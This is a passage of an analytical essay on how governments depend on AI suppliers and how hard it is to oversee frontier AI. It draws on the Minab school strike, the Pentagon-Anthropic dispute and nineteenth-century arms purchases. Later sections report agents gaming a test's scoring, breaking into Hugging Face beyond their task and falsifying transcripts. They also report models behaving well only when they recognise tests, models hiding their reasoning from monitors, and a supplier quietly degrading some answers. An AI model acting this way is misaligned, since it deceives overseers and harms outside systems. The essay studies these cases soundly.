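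Some facts do not depend on anonymous officials. According to Air Force Times, the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have struck before Maven.

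The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials would withhold them until after the November elections.

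Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously:

- In March, The Washington Post (2026) relayed a New York Times report that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The people choosing targets missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not share information.
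- In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's account, from three sources, that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence.
- In September, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarized a Bloomberg investigation. It said an internal review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

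These accounts largely agree that the information was out of date, but the role of AI is much less certain. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

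Even Maven's normal role is disputed. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. "Too much reliance on AI" could mean that software picked the school, or that people trusted an old entry because it appeared in a modern system. No public evidence shows which, if either, happened.

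The military may not be able to settle the question either. When reporters asked about a different strike that had killed a civilian, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without records of AI use, an investigator cannot tell whether an error came from a bad model, bad data or a careless reviewer.

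Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Such mistakes can happen without a system like Maven. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) replies that the important question is whether AI amplifies existing failures. If an analyst needs two hours to re-check a site, 100 targets take 200 hours and 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours. A military that strikes ten times as many targets with the same number of analysts must either check each one less thoroughly or start checking much earlier. The United States could have started earlier in this case, because it can check likely targets before a war begins.

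### Could more technical staff have prevented the harm?

| | Technical ignorance | Weak legal checks | Lack of political will | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Minor, since the rule was simple arithmetic | Yes, since neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal stopped it | Yes, the main reason it lasted | Yes, especially at the start |
| Bank models | Yes, the main problem | Yes, in some countries | Partly, since governments favoured light regulation | Partly, since the SEC approved some models early |
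| Minab | Possibly | Little sign of this | Possibly, given the reported staff cuts | Probably |

More technical staff would have helped most with the banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche's finding about overstretched supervisors suggests that more staff who understood the models would have caught some of the understated risk, though they would also have needed the power to reject a model. Even good modellers would have had no data on a housing crash that had not yet happened, which is a reason to have a fixed minimum as well.

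In Australia, a statistician could have exposed the problem with little extra work. Staff had already reviewed thousands of files by hand, so the department could have run the averaging rule on those files and counted the false debts. It ran pilots in 2015 but launched the full scheme without properly evaluating them. But officials who concealed legal advice might also have concealed a bad test result. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that it publish its algorithms so outside experts could examine them. Publication would have made the flaw harder to hide, because critics could have repeated the calculation.

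If the press accounts of Minab are right, analysts with time to look at recent images and the authority to remove a target would have been most useful. Specialists in AI models, such as those missing from the Pentagon's responsible-AI office, might have mattered less. Engineers could still have helped with one reported failure by connecting the database that held the analyst's note to the one that held the target list.

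## How much power does an AI supplier gain over a government that depends on it?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed, includes the text of the order. Claude was still part of the military's Maven system the next day, when the war began and missiles hit the school in Minab. The order gave the Defense Department six months to replace Claude.

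A supplier's power over a government depends largely on how long it would take to replace the product and what that would cost. The US government is unusually well protected because its main suppliers are American companies that it can regulate, exclude or compel. A government that rents its models from abroad has much less protection.

### Where the leverage comes from

A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can change or retire it for every customer at once, and customers may not notice a change. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for a policy of having one of its models recognize requests about developing frontier language models and answer them less effectively, without telling the user. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the company had mentioned the policy in the system card, the technical document released with the model. It kept the restriction but agreed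 to make it visible. Few ministries build language models, so few would have run into this limit, but a supplier could restrict other work in the same way.

Suppliers can also limit what customers do with a model, either in the contract or by training the model to refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to do its job, though they fixed the problem and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

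A supplier gains a different advantage if it alone knows how well the model performs. The hypothetical welfare agency tested its model on 1,500 old claims. If the agency kept those claims and the correct outcomes, it could run a rival's model on them and compare the two. If the supplier ran the test and kept the results, caseworkers would have to work out the correct outcomes again, which would take ten of them about a month at an hour per claim.

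Agencies also build their data and daily work around a product. They connect it to their databases, write instructions that suit it and redesign their forms. Suppose a rival offers the welfare agency an equally good model for $2 million a year, but moving to it would cost $3 million in new software, testing and training. Over a three-year contract, the present supplier can charge up to:

$2 million + ($3 million ÷ 3) = $3 million a year

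Below that price, the agency loses money by leaving. The supplier can charge half as much again as its rival without threatening anyone.

Switching to another supplier also means retraining staff. Caseworkers who have learned where one model goes wrong will not know where to look for mistakes in another model's decisions. An agency whose engineers have used only one product may also find it hard to judge whether a competing product is better.

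### What auditors found in 13 AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows how agencies can get into this position. The auditors chose 13 purchases: four at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, interviewed the officials involved, and also spoke to the Commerce Department. They identified six areas of difficulty from the problems that most of the five agencies raised, then confirmed that all five had trouble with each.

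| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding experts | Veterans Affairs officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier of software that helps assess benefit claims |
| Rights to data | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage assessments with federal and state partners, because it had not secured the rights |
| Slow purchasing | Veterans Affairs leaders said that some contracts took two years to award |
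| Defining requirements | Maven's early contracts were too vague to hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries |
| Testing | Officials at NIST said that no universal tests for AI existed |
| Price | Proposals for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle included AI licences at about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

The XM-30 licences would have cost more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of over 1,600 vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and looked for a cheaper arrangement. Refusing would have been harder if the vehicles had already depended on the software.

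Haste weakened some agencies' position with their suppliers. FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, but a new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines. It used an existing contract instead, and so could not require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase. GSA acquired a chatbot it hadn't asked for when the supplier of its building-maintenance software added one.

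The agencies also failed to record much of what they learned. In January 2023 Veterans Affairs dropped a system that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier how to improve the model but did not document this advice. As a result, other FEMA staff using the same contract might never hear of weaknesses that the supplier knew about.

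The government's budget office wants agencies to use a common online library to share what they learn. But none of the four agencies that made the purchases had a policy requiring officials to collect lessons. All four agreed to adopt one.

GAO picked the purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common these problems are across the government. Several involved older kinds of AI, such as facial comparison at airports. GAO also did not examine whether suppliers took advantage of the agencies' weaknesses, so the study is better evidence of how a government becomes dependent on suppliers than of what suppliers do with that dependence.

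### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had good relations with Anthropic until late 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

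In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

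The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the department's position general policy on 9 January 2026. His AI strategy favoured models free of limits on lawful military uses, as GAO reports, and required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The software reseller Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy* lists a 180-day deadline for including the clause and a target of deploying suppliers' latest models within 30 days of their public release.

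Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

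Anthropic refused. Trump issued his order, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The courts have split over whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

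On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

### What could Anthropic control?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the department's case against the company. In his memorandum of 2 March, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

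According to the undisputed evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down a finished model once it has delivered it to the department or its contractor, and it cannot see what the department asks the model. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions, so the "veto" Hegseth objected to was a contract term.

By late March the department had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. The appeals court's majority took this fear seriously, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down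 unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail.

The worry about refusals is reasonable because, although the department tests each new version of Claude before using it, no tester can try every situation a soldier might meet. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and nobody in the case disputed that the department could do so.

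The possibility of hidden flaws is a weaker argument for treating Anthropic as uniquely dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's distrust of the company were reason enough to exclude it. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If one company could hide a flaw from the department's testers, so could its competitors. The target of deploying new models within 30 days also gives the testers little time to look for such flaws.

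### How hard was it to leave?

Some agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it at once, and the Treasury removed it within a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Other users were less prepared. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no complete list of what relied on Claude. Trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. The removal was apparently unfinished in late September, when Huamani described it as something the department could continue, but conflicting court orders make it hard to tell how much of the delay was technical.

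The government still wanted Anthropic's newest models. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

The company had more to lose than the department. It estimated that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By refusing, it kept Claude's usage limits in place but lost much of its military business, while the department could turn to other companies. A supplier can therefore gain leverage from a better product and still lose a dispute with a customer this powerful.

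### Coercing a company without judging its product

On 12 June 2026 the US government used a stronger power over the same company, Anthropic. The Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Egyptian government, by contrast, could not stop its creditors' representatives from taking control of its revenue.

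Officials could order the withdrawal without being able to judge whether the models were dangerous or when they would be safe to bring back. The government may have had good test results in June, but outsiders cannot check. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

The case against Anthropic is better documented, and technical judgement seems to have had little influence on it. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. He finished the four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. If so, the memorandum's mistake about Anthropic's access is weak evidence of what the department's engineers knew, because officials may not have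 asked them.

Coercion also could not have given the department everything it wanted. Hegseth might have used the Defense Production Act to get Claude without its limits. But if Anthropic was right that the model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, an order would not have made it more reliable, and the department would still have needed its own testers to find out whether it was reliable enough.

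### Renting a model from abroad

A government that uses a foreign company's model depends on both the company and its home government. Any foreign ministry that had built a service on one of the two withdrawn models would have lost that service for 19 days in June, regardless of the terms of its contract. The ministry could not have overruled the Commerce Department, and Anthropic could not have helped.

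In *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, Wang (2025) compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and finds a similar inequality. The leading AI powers help their own companies expand abroad while constraining rivals. Countries with new AI industries negotiate with foreign companies and try to use foreign money and technology to build domestic industries. They can offer access to their markets, and access to a large market is worth more.

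China may soon restrict exports too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover installing a restricted model on computers overseas, but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

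If the draft rules take effect in this form, a foreign ministry could still rent a restricted model that runs in China, the arrangement that makes it most dependent on the supplier. But it might need Beijing's permission to run a private copy on its own computers, where the supplier could not switch it off.

### Open-weight models and second suppliers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. A government that has a copy can keep using it even if the developer shuts down or a foreign government bans further exports.

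| Arrangement | Can the supplier switch it off? | Can the supplier see how it is used? | Who makes the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's computers | Yes | Often | The supplier, which may replace the old version without asking |
| Supplier's model on government computers, like the military's Claude | No | No | The supplier, but the government can test it first |
| Open-weight model on government computers | No | No | The developer, or the government if it can adapt the model itself |

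Governments that want this independence have to use somewhat weaker models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A housing office would hardly notice a three-month lag, but an agency defending its networks against attackers who use the newest models might.

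A government that downloads a model's weights still needs testers to find out what the model will do. It also needs its own computers and engineers, which many dependent governments lack. The developer may also stop publishing weights. China's draft rules would simplify licensing for open-source exports, but those exports would still need a licence.

Using several suppliers is easier for most agencies. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the department's plan to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies a choice of chatbots. When Trump issued his order, GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, but the platform still had models from other companies. GSA also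 runs the same set of tests on each model, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price.

Using three American suppliers can protect a ministry outside the United States from a decision by one company, but not from US export controls. Nineteenth-century Japan had more protection because its military advisers came from rival countries. A ministry today could come closer to that level of protection by combining an American model with an open-weight one from China or Europe, though it would have to test both and make them work with the same records.

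A contract with a second supplier is not enough by itself. The welfare agency might switch within days if it has already run its 1,500 claims through a second model and trained some caseworkers to review that model's decisions. With only a signed contract, it will have to start testing after losing access to the first model.

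## Where does the comparison with the nineteenth century break down?

A powerful government today has much less to fear from its suppliers than Egypt had from its creditors. Khedive Ismail dismissed the European ministers in his cabinet in April 1879 and lost his throne within three months. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic in 2026, he risked a lawsuit. But AI models are harder to understand than steam engines, some can act on their own, and new versions appear every few months. These differences make weak oversight more dangerous.

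### Invasion, treaties and debt

Egypt and China bought weapons while stronger states were threatening them, and treaties limited the tariffs they could charge to pay for those weapons. An AI company can't threaten the United States or France in this way or limit their tariffs. A contract for a model doesn't pledge a country's customs revenue, and a government that stops paying loses the service but keeps control of its finance ministry.

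Most agencies today also have more time. When Shen Baozhen asked for 15,000 rifles in 1874, Japanese troops had already landed in Taiwan. Armed forces may still have good reason to hurry, but a welfare agency with a backlog of claims can usually spend six months testing a model first. Some of today's hurry comes from how leaders see their rivals. In the four countries Wang compared, leaders who perceived sharper competition over AI invested more in the state's ability to compete.

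A state that is safe from invasion may take longer to find out that its technology doesn't work. The battle of the Yalu exposed the Beiyang Fleet's weaknesses in a day, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years, and its mistakes harmed welfare recipients. Weak oversight is therefore less likely to bring down the government of a powerful state, but it can do just as much harm to the people the government deals with.

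Countries that rent foreign models are more exposed because the supplier's home government can cut them off, but losing access to a model is a much smaller loss than Egypt's.

### Renting instead of owning

Nineteenth-century governments could be tied to a purchase or a loan for decades. The battleship *Zhenyuan* reached China in 1885 and was still fighting twenty years later, by then for Japan. A government that chose the wrong ship had to keep it or find the money for another. Egypt's 1873 loan was to run for thirty years. By contrast, the hypothetical welfare agency could replace its model for $3 million, the equivalent of a year and a half of the rival's fees.

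Renting also removes one cause of the Chinese defeat, the failure to pay for newer ships and guns. A supplier usually offers newer models as part of its service, so an agency that neglects its technology for three years need not be left with a three-year-old model. But an agency that can't pay its bill may lose access to the model, whereas Li Hongzhang's underfunded ships could still put to sea.

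The welfare agency has to test its model more often than an inspector had to test a gun, because the model is updated frequently. Once a gun had passed, the inspector mainly had to watch for wear. The agency has to test every new version and prepare a new set of test claims whenever the benefit rules change substantially.

Renting makes a bad purchase less dangerous because the government can get out of it sooner. That helps only if someone notices the problem, and an agency that never retests could miss a fault introduced by a recent update.

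### What the engineers cannot explain

A French engineer at Yokosuka could explain how a steam engine worked, and Japanese students could later read the explanation in their own language. Nobody can explain a frontier model as fully. Its developers design the training process, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers, and nobody fully understands the calculations that use those numbers. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that leading developers admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it.

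Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Two leading teams have recently turned to more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's team moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Its team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts people could interpret. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months, partly because the need has become more urgent.

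The practical work has had some success. Nanda and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not want. The measured rate had dropped to 0 percent, but only because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nineteenth-century arsenals did not have this problem, because inspecting a rifle did not change how it fired.

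Other findings may be illusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many points without allowing for chance. If a scan covers 10,000 points and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active by chance alone. Meloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. They want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

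Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work, but that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI said was unintentional. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected monitoring to keep getting harder. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

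A government doesn't always need to know why a technology works. An inspector can reject a bad rifle by firing it, and the welfare agency can measure a model's error rate on old claims. Nineteenth-century experts also had gaps in their knowledge, and disagreed about which warships would win the next war. But an engineer who knows why a machine works can often predict what it will do under new conditions. The welfare agency has much less to go on when it receives a kind of claim on which it has never tested the model. This makes weak oversight more dangerous than it was in the nineteenth century, and hiring the supplier's engineers would solve less of the problem than it did at Yokosuka.

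### Agents that broke into real systems

Unlike a gun, which does nothing until someone fires it, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. In 2026, some agents chose steps that involved entering other organizations' computers.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the largest case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let METR's investigators examine records of the incident. In July, OpenAI had run a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

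The agents were told to break into practice targets in one specified way. In many cases the test's designers had unintentionally made this impossible, and the agents began looking for ways to fool the scoring software. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although METR found only small trials.

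Anthropic disclosed three smaller incidents that month after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the model connected. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and were too willing to do harm to complete the exercise. One model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

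The assessment found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic then recreated part of the most serious incident in a simulation. Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a report by the British government's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It is much better funded than its American counterpart, so money alone does not make this testing safe.

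These incidents are weak evidence about office chatbots. They all happened in cybersecurity tests where the Claude models ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that its new live monitors reliably catch it.

In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Henry concludes that the incident does not discredit monitoring, because that system was not running at the time. This is fair, though an attack is easier to catch in hindsight.

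Officials are a better historical comparison for AI agents than guns are. Chinese magistrates could collect illegal taxes partly because the emperor could audit so few of them. Agents have no financial motive, but they are similarly hard to supervise. Defense Department staff made 100,000 agents in a few months, and each new one reduces the share that a fixed number of reviewers can check. An emperor could also dismiss a magistrate or promote an honest one, whereas an agency can switch an agent off but usually depends on the developer to change how the underlying model behaves. Weak oversight of agents is therefore more dangerous than weak oversight of guns, especially where the agents can reach outside systems.

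### Does AI itself make a state more capable?

Unlike imported rifles, AI might help a government judge its next purchase. When Satsuma's technical adviser needed an English book on spinning, the translation took a year. A model can translate a manual in minutes and answer questions about it, which could help a small ministry with few experts.

Wang's broader argument builds on the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that preparing for war drove European rulers to build states that could tax and administer. Wang argues that competition over AI now pushes governments to get better at raising resources, directing industry and society, providing public goods, and gathering information. Investing in these abilities can then help governments make and carry out decisions more efficiently, which encourages further investment. Wang's evidence comes mainly from official statements, strategies and new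 institutions in four countries, all of which had responded to the competition. It is good evidence that governments are trying to become more capable, but not of how far they have succeeded.

If too few auditors limited what the Qing could collect, software that compared every county's accounts might have helped. But when the Australian government automated its checks under the Robodebt scheme, it greatly increased its ability to demand money without improving its ability to tell who owed it. AI can likewise add to a government's fiscal capacity while its technical oversight capacity stays the same, or shrinks because it has dismissed the people who did the checking.

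### Proofs that software can check

AI can also do some work that a government can use without having to trust the AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never crashing, for every input the proof covers. Even an unreliable AI can write the proof, because a separate program, the proof checker, checks each step and should reject the proof if it is wrong.

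The cost of verified code was already falling in May 2026, though Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described such code as too expensive for most practical use. In March, de Moura (2026) had reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for programs and proofs, and proved the result correct. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes an automated system that produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three software projects with almost no human labour, and also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

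Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project from October, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. An agency could not read proofs of that length, but it could verify them with a proof checker.

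However, the guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover particular entry points in each library, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of one kind of computer. They rule out crashes and certain memory errors, but they don't prevent a program from applying bad rules, so Robodebt's software could have had such a guarantee and still raised false debts.

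People also have to get the starting assumptions right. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the software company Succinct, reports that a mistake in the "trusted base", the part that a proof assumes is correct, had weakened a theorem. It recommends writing that part by hand and using AI only for the proofs. A proof may also not cover the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

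None of these projects proved anything about how a language model behaves, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet state "decides housing claims correctly" as a mathematical property. Proofs could make the ordinary software that confines an agent more secure, but they wouldn't necessarily have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, which began with a wrong setting.

### AI that reviews AI

Checking an AI's behaviour usually means reading a record of what it did, but agents produce far too much text for people to read. METR had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It used about $400,000 of computing credits to run AI agents that read the transcripts, and believes the investigation would have been infeasible without them.

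METR also lists the AI reviewers' mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, which made its behaviour sound more innocent than it was. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the reviewers had misled it.

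Anthropic has used AI review on an even larger scale. After its first, AI-assisted search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, it scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. If people had done that review at five minutes each, it would have taken:

9.2 million × 5 minutes ≈ 767,000 hours

At seven hours a day and 220 days a year, that is a year's work for about 500 people. The search found no further incidents as serious as the first four. But Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that it was in a simulation.

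An AI reviewer is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the welfare agency's model makes 20 wrong decisions a day and a second model normally catches 90 percent of errors, leaving two. If half the errors involve a type of payslip that both models misread, the second model misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, leaving 11. Unless people also check some of the decisions it passes, the agency may go on believing that the second model catches 90 percent of errors.

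AI review makes weak oversight less dangerous if a small agency staff uses it to decide what to inspect. If the agency replaces that staff with AI review, errors that the reviewing model shares with the model it reviews could go unnoticed for years.

### Months instead of decades

Tatsumi Hajime trained as a naval engineer for eleven years, first at Yokosuka and then in France. In January 2026 Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By 3 December it had named at least five later models in its publications: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

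Government oversight moves much more slowly. Veterans Affairs took two years to award some AI contracts, and GAO's survey of Pentagon organizations was more than a year old when it appeared. Xavier discusses the resulting "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report 2026. If governments act before the evidence is in, they may lock in weak or badly designed rules, but if they wait, people may be harmed.

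Tests can also become outdated, even for developers. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour as serious as that in its four incidents. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added one but expects that other gaps remain. The company supports pacing frontier AI development to give safety research more time, which a single ministry cannot arrange.

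Technology also changed during the nineteenth century, and China lost the Battle of the Yalu in 1894 to a Japanese fleet with newer, faster ships. Much of what an agency learns about oversight remains useful when its AI model changes, because staff still need to know the benefit rules, how to draw a sample and how to keep records. Their knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses is less durable. Rapid change makes weak oversight more dangerous, because an agency that starts training testers only after it adopts a model may be using a different one by the time they are ready.

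### What carries over

The judgements in this table are inferences from the evidence on each period.

| Nineteenth-century pattern | Does it apply to frontier AI? | Effect on the danger of weak oversight |
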